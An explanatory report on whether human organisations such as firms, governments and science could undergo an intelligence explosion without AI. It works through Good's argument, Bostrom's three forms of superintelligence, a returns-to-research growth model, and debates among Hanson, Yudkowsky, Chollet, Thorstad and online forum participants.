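# Can organisations undergo an intelligence explosion without AI?

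## What an intelligence explosion is and why organisations are a test case

An intelligence explosion is a run of self-improvements in which each gain in a system's capability makes the next gain come sooner. The term comes from the study of artificial intelligence, where it describes what might happen once AI systems can design better AI systems. Organisations are an older kind of system that works at improving itself. Companies, governments and scientific communities do things no single person could, such as designing an airliner, and they spend heavily on research, training and reorganisation. None of them has improved at a runaway rate. Whether one could depends on what exactly the argument for an explosion is, and on whether any part of it applies only to machines.

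### Good's argument

The argument is usually traced to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he fitted it into a single paragraph. Its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
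3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. If each machine designs a better one, but the improvement shrinks each time, step 3 can hold forever without an explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which tries to turn Good's paragraph into a question about returns on investment, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the missing premise. Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis, which says that among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good did not argue for this premise in that paragraph.

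Step 3 has a gap too. Good compared his machine with "any man", but teams design machines. A computer that was better at design than any individual engineer might still design worse computers than the team that built it, and then the chain would never start. The machine has to be better than its makers working together, so Good's argument, once corrected, already includes an organisation as the standard the machine must beat.

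Organisations can also take the machine's place in the argument. Suppose that an organisation surpasses any person, and any existing group, at designing organisations. Designing an organisation is intellectual work, since it involves deciding how to divide labour, whom to hire and how to catch mistakes, so step 2 still holds. The organisation could then design a better one, and so on. Good's definition requires superiority in all intellectual activities, but the argument depends only on superiority in designing things of the system's own kind.

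Good did not think that the machine was essential. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that if machine intelligence has a ceiling, the main hope of an "explosive" development in the sciences and arts would lie with specially bred men and women. He also remarked that if several machines communicated tightly enough, it would be a matter of definition whether they were one machine or many. Yudkowsky likewise writes of "agencies" rather than agents to include well-coordinated groups.

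Good saw human groups as handicapped because committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow. He also suggested in a note that business organisations and countries can be too large to work well. These are reasons to expect the loop of self-improvement to be slow or weak in an organisation, but they do not show that there is no loop.

By the parity argument, the reasoning that predicts an explosion in AI therefore also predicts one in organisations, unless someone names a relevant difference. Versions of the argument appeared in online discussions in 2012, under the title *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, and again in 2014. It makes organisations a test case because they have existed for centuries and have tried to improve themselves, with results that anyone can look up.

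### Organisations and superintelligence

In this report, an organisation is a group of people who coordinate towards some ends, together with the tools and records they use. Firms and ministries fit this definition easily, while a scientific field fits more loosely because nobody directs it, though its members do build on and check one another's work. The report covers only organisations that have no AI doing research in their members' place, since an explosion in an organisation with such an AI would just be an AI explosion.

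Superintelligence is harder to define, but it usually means a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the term, at first excluded organisations. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) left open what a superintelligence might be made of, including networked computers or cultured brain tissue, but ruled out companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

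By 2014 he had made room for groups. His book distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises:

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. An example would be a mind no cleverer than a good lawyer's that reads a year's worth of case files in an afternoon.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and improves when it gains more of them or organises them better. An example would be a research community that outclassed present-day science as thoroughly as present-day science outclasses a lone scholar.
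- A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, at any speed. The nearest example is the gap between people and other animals: a thousand chimpanzees with a thousand years would not arrive at algebra.

Existing organisations lean towards the collective form. They do well on tasks that split into parts people can work on at the same time, do badly on tasks that don't, and are often slow. The reading-group guide gives the example of a shop employee who tries to stop a thief. The shop responds as quickly as an individual would, but the company does no extra problem-solving on the spot. Any intelligence it adds comes from procedures and incentives it set up earlier, perhaps months or years before.

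That does not make organisations collective superintelligences in Bostrom's sense. The encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence*, by the forum editors Leo and Pablo, gives his definition as many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any *current* cognitive system. Today's organisations are among those current systems, so none of them can meet the definition. Accordingly, AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations superintelligent only "in a limited sense". Bostrom's general definition is also vague, and the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) notes in *Danger Ahead With AI* that Bostrom concedes this.

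Whether Toyota is already superintelligent depends on what it is compared with, but this matters little here. The definition of superintelligence doesn't affect the answer to the factual question of whether Toyota's improvements could make further improvements come faster and faster.

### Exponential growth and explosion

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, which may be very long, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". Yudkowsky's example is productivity in the developed countries, which by one account grew exponentially at around 0.75 per cent a year for much of the twentieth century, doubling about once every 93 years. An explosion requires the doubling time itself to shrink. Good used "explosive" more loosely, to mean "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", but speed alone is a poor test, because growth can be fast with a constant doubling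 time and can stay slow for a long time while the doubling time shrinks.

Yudkowsky borrows the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. For self-improvement, k is the average number of further improvements of equal size that one improvement sets off. The cascade dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The time between steps matters just as much. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A constant k above 1 with a fixed delay produces exponential growth,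 which is not yet an explosion in the strict sense.

We need a slightly richer model to see when doubling times shrink. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, provides one. Forethought built the model for AI systems that improve AI software, but nothing in the algebra refers to software.

Their illustration also applies to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Suppose it produces one paper a month, and the findings from two papers are enough to double its output, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, because the laboratory now writes two a month. If the one after that needs eighteen, it takes four and a half months, and progress slows even though the laboratory keeps getting better. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half,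 and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up when the laboratory's output grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

In general form, let A be the organisation's capability, where A doubles when the organisation gets through as much research as two of its former selves would. Let E be its cumulative research input, the total of all the research effort so far. Set both to 1 at the start. The model has two assumptions:

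A = E^r

rate of growth of E = c × A, with c a constant

The exponent r, the returns parameter, is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The second line describes a closed loop, in which the system produces all the improvements it depends on. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes the same assumption for AI, with research labour proportional to the level of the software.

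The result takes three steps. For A to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. Meanwhile the organisation is twice as capable at every corresponding stage, so it does that research at twice the speed. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next three go as follows.

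| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | First four doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 10, 20, 40, 80 |
| 1 | equally long | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 2 | about 0.71 times as long | 10, 7.1, 5, 3.5 |

At r = 0.5, capability rises by the same absolute amount every year. At r = 1, growth is exponential. At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and under the formula capability becomes infinite about 34 years from the start. No real system reaches infinite capability, so this result is best read as growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

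Growth accelerates only when r exceeds 1, but a system below that threshold can still improve a great deal. Forethought works through an example in which r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet capability still rises roughly thirtyfold in under a year. An organisation that began with an unusually short doubling time could therefore transform itself without undergoing an intelligence explosion.

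The model leaves out a good deal. It holds r constant, although physical limits must eventually lower it. Forethought also notes that it ignores "stepping on toes", the duplication of effort when people work at the same time. Thinking is its only input, but research also needs experiments, which may take a brilliant team as long as a dull one. It assumes that improvements take effect immediately, when in practice AI systems take time to train, and organisations need time to train people and change their habits. It also treats growth as smooth, whereas organisations tend to change in sudden jumps.

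The closed loop may be the least realistic assumption for a single firm, which hires graduates trained by universities and buys software written by other firms. Models of this kind are disputed even for AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they rest on weak data and may be misspecified. Estimates of r for different kinds of software range from below 1 to above 1. The model is still useful because it requires people who expect an explosion, and people who rule one out, to specify which quantity they disagree about.

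### Growing fast and outpacing rivals

Discussions of organisational explosions tend to conflate whether an organisation could rapidly become far more capable with whether it could pull ahead of its rivals. Either could happen without the other. If every firm in an industry copied the rest, all of them might accelerate at the same pace and none would pull ahead. Conversely, a country that alone held a decisive weapon might dominate the others without getting any better at improving itself.

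Yudkowsky asks why, if knowledge compounds, the leading nation is not vastly ahead of the runner-up. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. He contrasts this with the ancestors of humans, who moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

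In the model, accelerating growth turns a small lead into a large one, provided that improvements do not leak to rivals. Suppose two organisations follow the same growth path, one a year ahead of the other, with no copying between them. With the figures in the table, the leader's advantage at r = 0.5 starts at 10 per cent and shrinks towards zero. At r = 1 it stays at 7 per cent. At r = 2 it starts at 6 per cent and grows, and a year before the leader reaches the point where the formula breaks down, it is four times as capable as its rival. If improvements leak quickly enough, the lead stays small whatever r is.

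Copying alone would stop any company from leaving all its competitors behind, so we learn little about r from the fact that none has. The absence of runaway acceleration across organisations as a whole, including science, is better evidence.

There are three broad answers to whether an organisation could undergo an intelligence explosion. The first is that it could, if its members found a good enough way to share information, raise their own abilities or filter out bad ideas. The second is that it could not, because the returns to research are too low for any system, including AI, to accelerate for long. The third is that AI could but organisations could not, because an organisation cannot redesign or copy its members' brains.

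## The case that organisations could improve themselves explosively

Few people have defended the first of these answers outright. The best case for it combines arguments from two online discussions, in 2012 and 2014. Each participant contributed part of the argument, but most did not believe all of it.

### Organisations that already improve themselves

The 2012 discussion began with a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, by a newcomer who wrote as sbenthall. The post started from the common worry that a clever enough machine will try to improve its own thinking, because better thinking helps with almost any goal, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differ from ours. The logic seemed sound to sbenthall, who argued that organisations already fitted this description.

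Organisations have goals, at least in the sense that economists routinely model them as having preferences, and they are good at achieving them. An organisation also includes its computers, so its capacity to think is not limited by its members' brains. If it can raise money, it can buy more computation, hire analysts and pay for research. Many organisations do these things to make better decisions, so they are already working to enhance their own cognition. One of sbenthall's examples was the American retail chain CVS, which collects data when customers swipe their loyalty cards. It later mines the data for patterns in how to stock shelves and set prices, an analysis that no individual could do alone.

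Tim Tyler, who makes video essays on machine intelligence, had reached a similar view in 2009. He regarded companies as already being self-improving systems, and expected later self-improving systems to evolve from them.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a group that studied AI risk, had told sbenthall that organisations were not versatile enough to count. A firm may beat the median human at digging oil wells, but no firm beats people at everything from proving theorems to composing novels. In the post, sbenthall replied that only the skills relevant to a system's goals should matter. One commenter thought this standard was too easy to meet. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would pass because its only goal was chess. The commenter thought generality was the ability to learn new skills, as people learn the flute without having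 evolved to play it. But sbenthall answered that organisations can acquire skills too, for example by hiring a flute player when they need one.

The better reply is that an organisation can hire people with the skills it lacks, though this only works for skills that somebody already has. The dispute may not matter much for an explosion, since a firm that will never produce a decent novel could still get better at designing organisations.

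Organisations can use one improvement to help make the next. Some commenters denied this, and sbenthall gave the counterexample of a software company that writes its own issue tracker, the program in which developers record faults and coordinate repairs. The developers use the tracker to organise their work on it, so a better version helps them to improve it again, along with everything else they write. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had hoped to build such loops deliberately. However, the feedback could be tiny. If each improvement to the tracker sets off a tenth of another one, the cascade factor k is 0.1 and the process soon dies out.

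sbenthall counted the power to fund AI research among an organisation's means of enhancement, but this report asks about organisations without AI, so that part of the case must be excluded. The remaining case depends on people and the ordinary software they use. One commenter could think of no way for an organisation to improve itself recursively without using an AI.

In the post, sbenthall argued that powerful organisations with hostile aims deserve attention before hypothetical machines do, but did not forecast an explosion. In the comments, sbenthall even doubted that an AI could get far by improving its algorithms alone, because many kinds of problem have known limits on how efficiently any algorithm can solve them.

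### The parity argument

The parity argument needs weaker assumptions, because it leaves open whether either organisations or AI systems will undergo an intelligence explosion. It appeared in 2014 in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, part of researcher Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book.

The case grew out of a puzzle about Bostrom's definitions. One participant wrote that if something special happens once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should at first sight expect something similar once an organisation reaches it. Another answered that Wal-Mart and South Korea have far more general problem-solving power than any living human, yet are unlikely to improve themselves explosively. The first participant asked why not, and whether the only reason was that organisations had been superintelligent for a while and had not exploded so far.

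That question is awkward for anyone who expects an AI explosion because of a general argument about self-improvement. If the only reason to treat organisations differently from AI is that they haven't improved explosively so far, then the argument has failed in the one case where we can check it.

The participant said that the arguments for an AI explosion seem to apply equally to organisations, because they do not refer to being a software agent. Good's steps support this, since an organisation can take the machine's place in them.

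The participant did not predict an organisational explosion, and in the same comment called it reasonable not to expect one soon. They added that stories separating organisations from AI are not "that hard to come by", and asked only that people tell one. Any difference people name then becomes a premise of the argument for an AI explosion. If the difference is that software can rewrite its own workings while an organisation cannot rewrite its members' brains, the argument depends on AI systems being able to rewrite themselves usefully. That claim is more specific than Good's and needs its own evidence.

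### Routes to an explosion

The participant who had mentioned Wal-Mart then considered how an organisation might race ahead without AI or software copies of human brains. One way was to monopolise a technology that brought overwhelming wealth or destructive power, though this would not really be a gain in intelligence. The participant suggested that an organisation would better fit the idea of an intelligence explosion if it found a clever way to enhance its members biologically (with a remarkable new drug, say), share information faster, or filter out bad ideas.

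The comment did not explain how these gains would compound, but each could make further gains of the same kind easier. Chemists who took the drug would be better at finding its successor. Researchers who could learn within a minute what their colleagues already knew would spend less time rediscovering it, which would leave those working on communication more time to improve it. A good filter would also catch bad proposals for new filters.

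Any one route to improvement may reach a limit. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year, of which 5 turn out to be good, and has plenty of ideas waiting. A filter that removes half the bad ideas without losing any good ones raises the yield to about 9.5 good ideas per 100 tests. Removing half of the remaining bad ideas raises it to about 17. Even a perfect filter could only raise it to 100, which is 20 times the original yield. To go further, the laboratory would have to run more tests or think of better ideas, and abler members or faster communication could help it do so.

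The strongest version of the view therefore relies on several routes. The participant who made the parity argument similarly said that an explosion would presumably involve many successive improvements, including changes in how members interact and in what each of them does. Independent gains multiply, so an organisation that doubled its output by each of three routes would produce eight times as much, though an explosion would require it to keep finding such gains.

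According to the comment that proposed the routes, they all rely on a huge first-mover advantage, which might arise in three ways. The key insights might be easy to hide. Their effect might become enormous past some threshold, too quickly for anyone else to respond. Or rivals might refuse to copy them, for example because the drug was taboo and only one organisation was willing to use it.

The reply was that these are mostly conditions for outpacing rivals, which was not the main question. That seems right, and open exchange might even speed everyone up, since each laboratory would benefit from the others' findings. The exception is a sudden, very large effect, which would make acceleration more likely with or without secrecy.

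### The organisation of science

A long run of improvements is more plausible if existing organisations are very far from the best they could be. Phil Goetz, another participant in the 2014 discussion, thought this was true of science, because the number of great figures had not grown in proportion to the number of people. He wrote that Athens in the fourth century BC produced Aristotle with probably a few hundred intellectuals, and that Europe had Newton in 1700 with under 200 million people. He added that we may now have 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers as in the great days of Vienna, but we do not have 1,000 Mozarts.

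(Another participant pointed out that Goetz had picked those places because they had an Aristotle and a Newton.)

Using four lists of significant advances in science and technology, Goetz also found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of journals rose by a similar factor over the same period, and he guessed that the number of scientists did too. If so, the number of significant advances per year stayed roughly the same even as the number of scientists grew.

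Goetz blamed organisation. Scientists can make more discoveries, but the scientific community cannot absorb them. Researchers in a field can collectively read only a limited number of papers, and they tend to read what others have already cited, so attention concentrates on a few authors. According to Goetz, a model in which citations attract more citations explains nearly all of the observed pattern, and the quality of the papers explains almost none of it. He claimed that fixing these failures of sharing and filtering would produce results "similar to a fast singularity", meaning the sort of abrupt transformation people expect from an AI explosion.

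According to the thread, there would be "maybe 6 orders of magnitude" more important advances each year if output rose in proportion to input. This does not follow from the earlier figures, since returning to the output per scientist of 1800 would recover only three or four orders of magnitude. Higher spending per scientist might account for the rest, but the comment does not explain the number.

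The gap looks just as strange in economic data. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) puts growth in 1930 at about 2 per cent a year and says the number of researchers has increased 25-fold since then. If growth had scaled with the number of researchers, it would now be about 50 per cent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million in 2018. The essay presents this result as absurd. Goetz's view implies that much of the gap is due to waste, but the gap could equally mean that nobody should have expected progress to scale with the number of researchers.

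Several participants in the 2014 discussion preferred a simpler explanation: earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. For the first paper, which led to a Nobel prize, researchers made some graphene, attached a few wires and measured it at low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment in the same area required laying boron nitride on a large, pristine sheet of graphene, adding a second sheet without letting the two touch, wiring the stack in exact places and then destroying the base it sat on. The same participant noted that if organisation were the whole problem, we could shrink science to its size in the 1700s without losing any progress, which seemed very dubious.

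Goetz was not persuaded, because he thought his model of attention already explained how fame is distributed at any one moment and over time, leaving little for easy discoveries to explain. He also suggested that when problems get too hard, researchers build better tools until they can make progress again, which should keep returns fairly steady. Neither side had evidence that could settle the disagreement, and a defender of the low-hanging-fruit explanation admitted that each of the rival explanations was broadly consistent with the facts.

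Goetz's own account of fame points to a further problem with the figures. He suggested that people pick the most impressive achievement of each generation and call the person behind it an Einstein, with little idea of how hard it was. If the compilers of his lists did something similar, they would list the same number of advances for each generation, whatever science achieved, and advances per scientist would fall exactly as fast as the number of scientists rose. Some of the thousandfold decline may therefore result from how the lists were compiled. Some of it is probably real, because researchers cannot build on a discovery that nobody reads about.

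Suppose Goetz is right anyway, and a reorganisation makes science 1,000 times as productive. Even a single jump of that size could have a large effect. If r is 0.5 and the first doubling of capability would have taken ten years, it now takes less than four days. Each later doubling still takes twice as long as the one before, yet after ten years capability has risen about a thousandfold. Most people would call that a singularity, although the proportional growth rate falls throughout. It would become an explosion only if the improved science led to further improvements at an increasing rate.

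The thread's formula for a "fast take-off" has the same limitation. In it, knowledge, k, grows at a rate equal to its current level, dk/dt = k. (This k is unrelated to the cascade factor.) Knowledge then grows exponentially, which is the case r = 1 and falls short of an explosion.

### What the view needs

For an organisation without AI researchers to undergo an intelligence explosion, all of the following would have to be true:

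1. Organisations are better than individuals at the work that matters for the loop, which is designing and improving organisations.
2. Existing organisations fall far short of what people could achieve with better sharing, abler members or better filtering. Goetz's claim about science is an extreme version of this.
3. Improvements raise the organisation's ability to make further improvements, as with the issue tracker, and the organisation can produce most of them itself.
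4. The organisation can spread an improvement among its members and keep it when they leave.
5. Returns stay high enough for long enough. In the model, r has to remain above 1. Neither discussion offered much of an argument for this.
6. The limits of human members, such as slow speech and brains that nobody can redesign at will, do not stop the process early on.
7. Whatever has prevented an explosion so far is something that an organisation could remove.

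The claim that one organisation would also leave all the others behind needs an eighth premise, that its rivals could not or would not copy its improvements in time.

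## Two opposed explanations of why no organisation has exploded

Almost everyone who has written on the question accepts that organisations improve themselves and that none has exploded, but they disagree about why none has. Some think the obstacles would stop any self-improving system, including AI (the general-limits view). Others think the obstacles come from the people in organisations, so software might go much further (the human-limits view).

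### The general-limits view

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that progress depends on too many people for one small group to pull far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson began his argument with how people use some tools to improve others. Occasionally a set of tools improves rapidly together, but these bursts usually end soon. He counted at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

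Engelbart's team, which built computer tools to help it build better tools, foresaw much of modern computing but never became radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tool. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds, or a single one, to do better.

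The argument depends on improvements being small, numerous and scattered among many people. It would look much weaker if a small, secretive group kept improving its tools faster than the rest of the world for decades. Hanson himself noted that the best competitor's lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks. He thought leaks were the main reason the gains from farming and industry spread more widely than those from some earlier innovations.

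Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Hanson's argument is mostly about whether one organisation can outpace its rivals. The rare bursts he counted sped up the whole economy, and his argument doesn't rule out another. So it explains better why no firm has exploded on its own than why science as a whole hasn't. It would also be weaker against an AI that could run enough copies of itself to form its own community of builders and users.

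François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, made a broader case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. What a mind can do depends on its body, upbringing and surroundings, so nobody can make it arbitrarily clever by improving the brain alone.
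2. Most human intelligence lies outside brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A gifted child raised in the jungle would achieve little.
3. It is therefore civilisation that will build an AI cleverer than a person, and that AI will be no more able than a person to build its successor alone.
4. Civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years, but its progress is "measurably linear". Physics, for instance, arguably advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950.

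The third step repeats the correction Good's argument needed, that a machine has to outperform its makers working together. Only the fourth step bears directly on organisations. In Forethought's model, steady linear progress in a closed loop corresponds to r = 0.5, well below the threshold for acceleration. If the number of scientists also grew for outside reasons, such as a rising population, the true value of r would be even lower, because the same progress would have taken more research.

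In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview, Chollet accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real. But he argues that progress is slow because once someone improves one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a research project takes ten months, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. If the researchers thought twice as fast, they would finish in seven and a half months. Even if they thought infinitely fast, they would still need five months unless someone sped up the experiments. Communication can also slow progress, because more capable parts may be harder to coordinate.

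Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Human knowledge of Go was the kind of skill Chollet had in mind, which no individual could have rebuilt alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days, which shows that a self-contained system can sometimes overtake what a civilisation has accumulated. However, Go suits such a system unusually well because its rules are exact and a computer can play out every experiment internally, while no comparable simulator exists for managing a hospital.

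Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the theorem gives equal weight to every imaginable world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. In a world with regularities, someone who has seen a coin land heads 150 times and tails 75 times can reasonably expect heads about two times in three, and the same rule works for a coin with any other bias. Some methods are more general than others in our world, so the theorem doesn't help explain why organisations have not exploded. The bottleneck argument is much stronger, but there would be strong evidence against it if one part of a system kept accelerating for a long time while everything around it stayed the same.

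The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang found the idea of an explosion less plausible the more closely he examined its hidden assumptions. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, reports Chiang's claim that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. De Vries mostly agrees with this claim, but he thinks another of Chiang's assumptions undermines the essay.

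An organisation falls between an individual and a civilisation. A large company takes its mathematics, its trained staff and most of its equipment from outside. If Chiang is right, its self-improvement always depends on these inputs, and a firm that cut itself off would slow down even if its people were excellent. An isolated organisation that kept pace with everyone else for a long time would give us reason to doubt him. His claim doesn't explain why civilisation itself hasn't exploded, which requires a further premise about returns, such as Chollet's.

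One possible explanation is sbenthall's point about the limits of algorithms, which a commenter in the 2012 discussion made in more detail. For many of the problems an AI would have to solve, the best known methods take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Another participant gave the example of finding a travelling salesman's shortest route through a set of cities, where doubling the computing power might allow one more city. The difficulty is in the problem, so it would be the same for a person, a ministry or a machine. But the limit concerns the hardest cases. The first commenter conceded that typical problems often have a structure that special methods can exploit, and for many purposes a fairly short route is good enough.

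The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most systematic version of the general-limits view in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves repeatedly and so undergo sustained, accelerating growth in general intelligence. He argues that so strong a claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it: good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, physical resources run short, and intelligence has grown more slowly than the hardware behind it.

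Thorstad also thinks that the main arguments for an explosion fail. Chalmers's argument rests on the proportionality thesis, and Thorstad accuses him of conflating intelligence with the capacity to design intelligent systems, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains. A system could become more intelligent without becoming proportionally better at designing its successor. The same is true of an organisation. For example, a bank that gets twice as good at pricing loans may be no better at reorganising itself.

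His dispute with Bostrom is more mathematical. Bostrom sums up the speed of improvement in a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. If design effort stayed constant, recalcitrance must have halved with each doubling. If the system then takes over the design work, effort doubles along with intelligence. Twice the effort against half the recalcitrance makes improvement four times as fast. The next doubling is twice as large, so it takes half as long. If the first doubling took a year, all the later ones together would take only one more year. This growth is faster than any finite value of r allows in Forethought's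 model.

Thorstad rejects the starting figure. According to a second *Summary* of his paper, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks hardware took roughly 18 months to double and intelligence grew much more slowly. On his account, recalcitrance has been rising over the past fifty years.

This depends on how one measures intelligence, which has no natural unit. Suppose that each doubling of hardware adds 100 points to a chess program's rating. Returns diminish when measured in points, because each further 100 points requires twice as much hardware. But each 100 points also multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so those odds grow exponentially with the number of doublings. Forethought's definition avoids the problem by measuring capability as research output. It would seriously weaken Thorstad's case if several successive doublings of research input each more than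 doubled that output.

Diminishing returns do not rule out acceleration by themselves either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* includes economists' evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, which seems to undercut forecasts of explosive growth. It also reports Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's reply that growth can still feed on itself if the returns to producing ideas diminish slowly enough. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same objection to Thorstad. Another participant replied that Thorstad lists diminishing returns as only one of five reasons for doubt and never calls them decisive. That is fair, but it means his argument leaves an explosion unproven without showing that one is impossible.

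### The human-limits view

In a separate comparison of corporations with superintelligences, Yudkowsky argues that companies can only improve themselves so far because nearly all of their thinking happens inside their employees' brains. A company can change people's duties, pay and training, but not how their brains learn or reason, so it cannot change most of the basic procedures that run it. He remarks that when companies do try to improve their own thinking, they tend to get bogged down in bureaucracy and internal rules rather than breed better executives.

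AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* helps to explain this by noting that humans have no distinction between software and hardware. An engineer's skill is part of the physical structure of her brain, so her employer cannot copy it, edit it and install the new version in her colleagues.

Yudkowsky's second reason is that corporations show little interest in improving how they think. His example is the internal prediction market, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and the odds serve as the company's forecast. Very few companies have set one up, perhaps because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers.

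If companies cannot alter the minds that run them, the obstacle is permanent, at least with present biology. If they merely don't want to improve, a company that did want to might get much further, which favours the view that organisations could explode. Engelbart's team had plenty of motivation and still didn't explode, which suggests that motivation isn't enough. The inability to alter minds therefore has to be most of the explanation, and it would be refuted if a group of people with ordinary brains kept improving faster and faster after changing only how they worked together.

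In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky extended the explanation to science. He broadly agreed that scientific progress has been linear in recent decades, but blamed this mainly on human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", which he would not expect of a single unified agent. He also pointed out that brains can't grow to hold everything a field has discovered, and that each newborn has to start from scratch. He disagreed with Chollet about the longer historical record, and said that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. Exponential growth still falls short of an explosion, so the graph rebuts Chollet's claim about linear progress but not his conclusion.

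Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon stressed a different feature of AI in a paper that sbenthall's 2012 post argued against. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding (2020) quotes their central claim that once people have built an AI that designs AI better than they do, any improvement it makes to itself also improves the intelligence that makes the improvements. An organisation can do this only in part. When a company buys a better accounting system, the people who choose the next system are no cleverer than before, although they may be better informed.

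Muehlhauser told sbenthall that organisations were not versatile enough and that they inherit their members' limits. He argued that people are not especially rational and that their brains have to fit inside a skull, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

But sbenthall counted computers as part of an organisation, so an organisation that owns the machines would also have most of the advantages that Muehlhauser and Salamon listed for AI, such as greater computing power. This argument works well for calculation and memory but less well for research, because people still have to think through every new idea unless the computers do the research themselves. A simple test of Muehlhauser and Salamon's position is whether programs that can edit themselves freely produce smaller and smaller improvements. If they did, being able to improve the improver would not be the advantage that Muehlhauser and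 Salamon took it for.

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applies the same ratio to organisations as to AI, but he gives organisations a high recalcitrance. He writes that the world puts a vast effort into making organisations and networks work better, and that this raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. At 2 per cent, capacity doubles in 35 years. Some of the effort only prevents decline, because efficient organisations soon become inefficient as circumstances change. He can imagine the rate of reform jumping suddenly, but even then he expects nothing faster than a slow take-off, because organisations run by humans have to work at a human pace.

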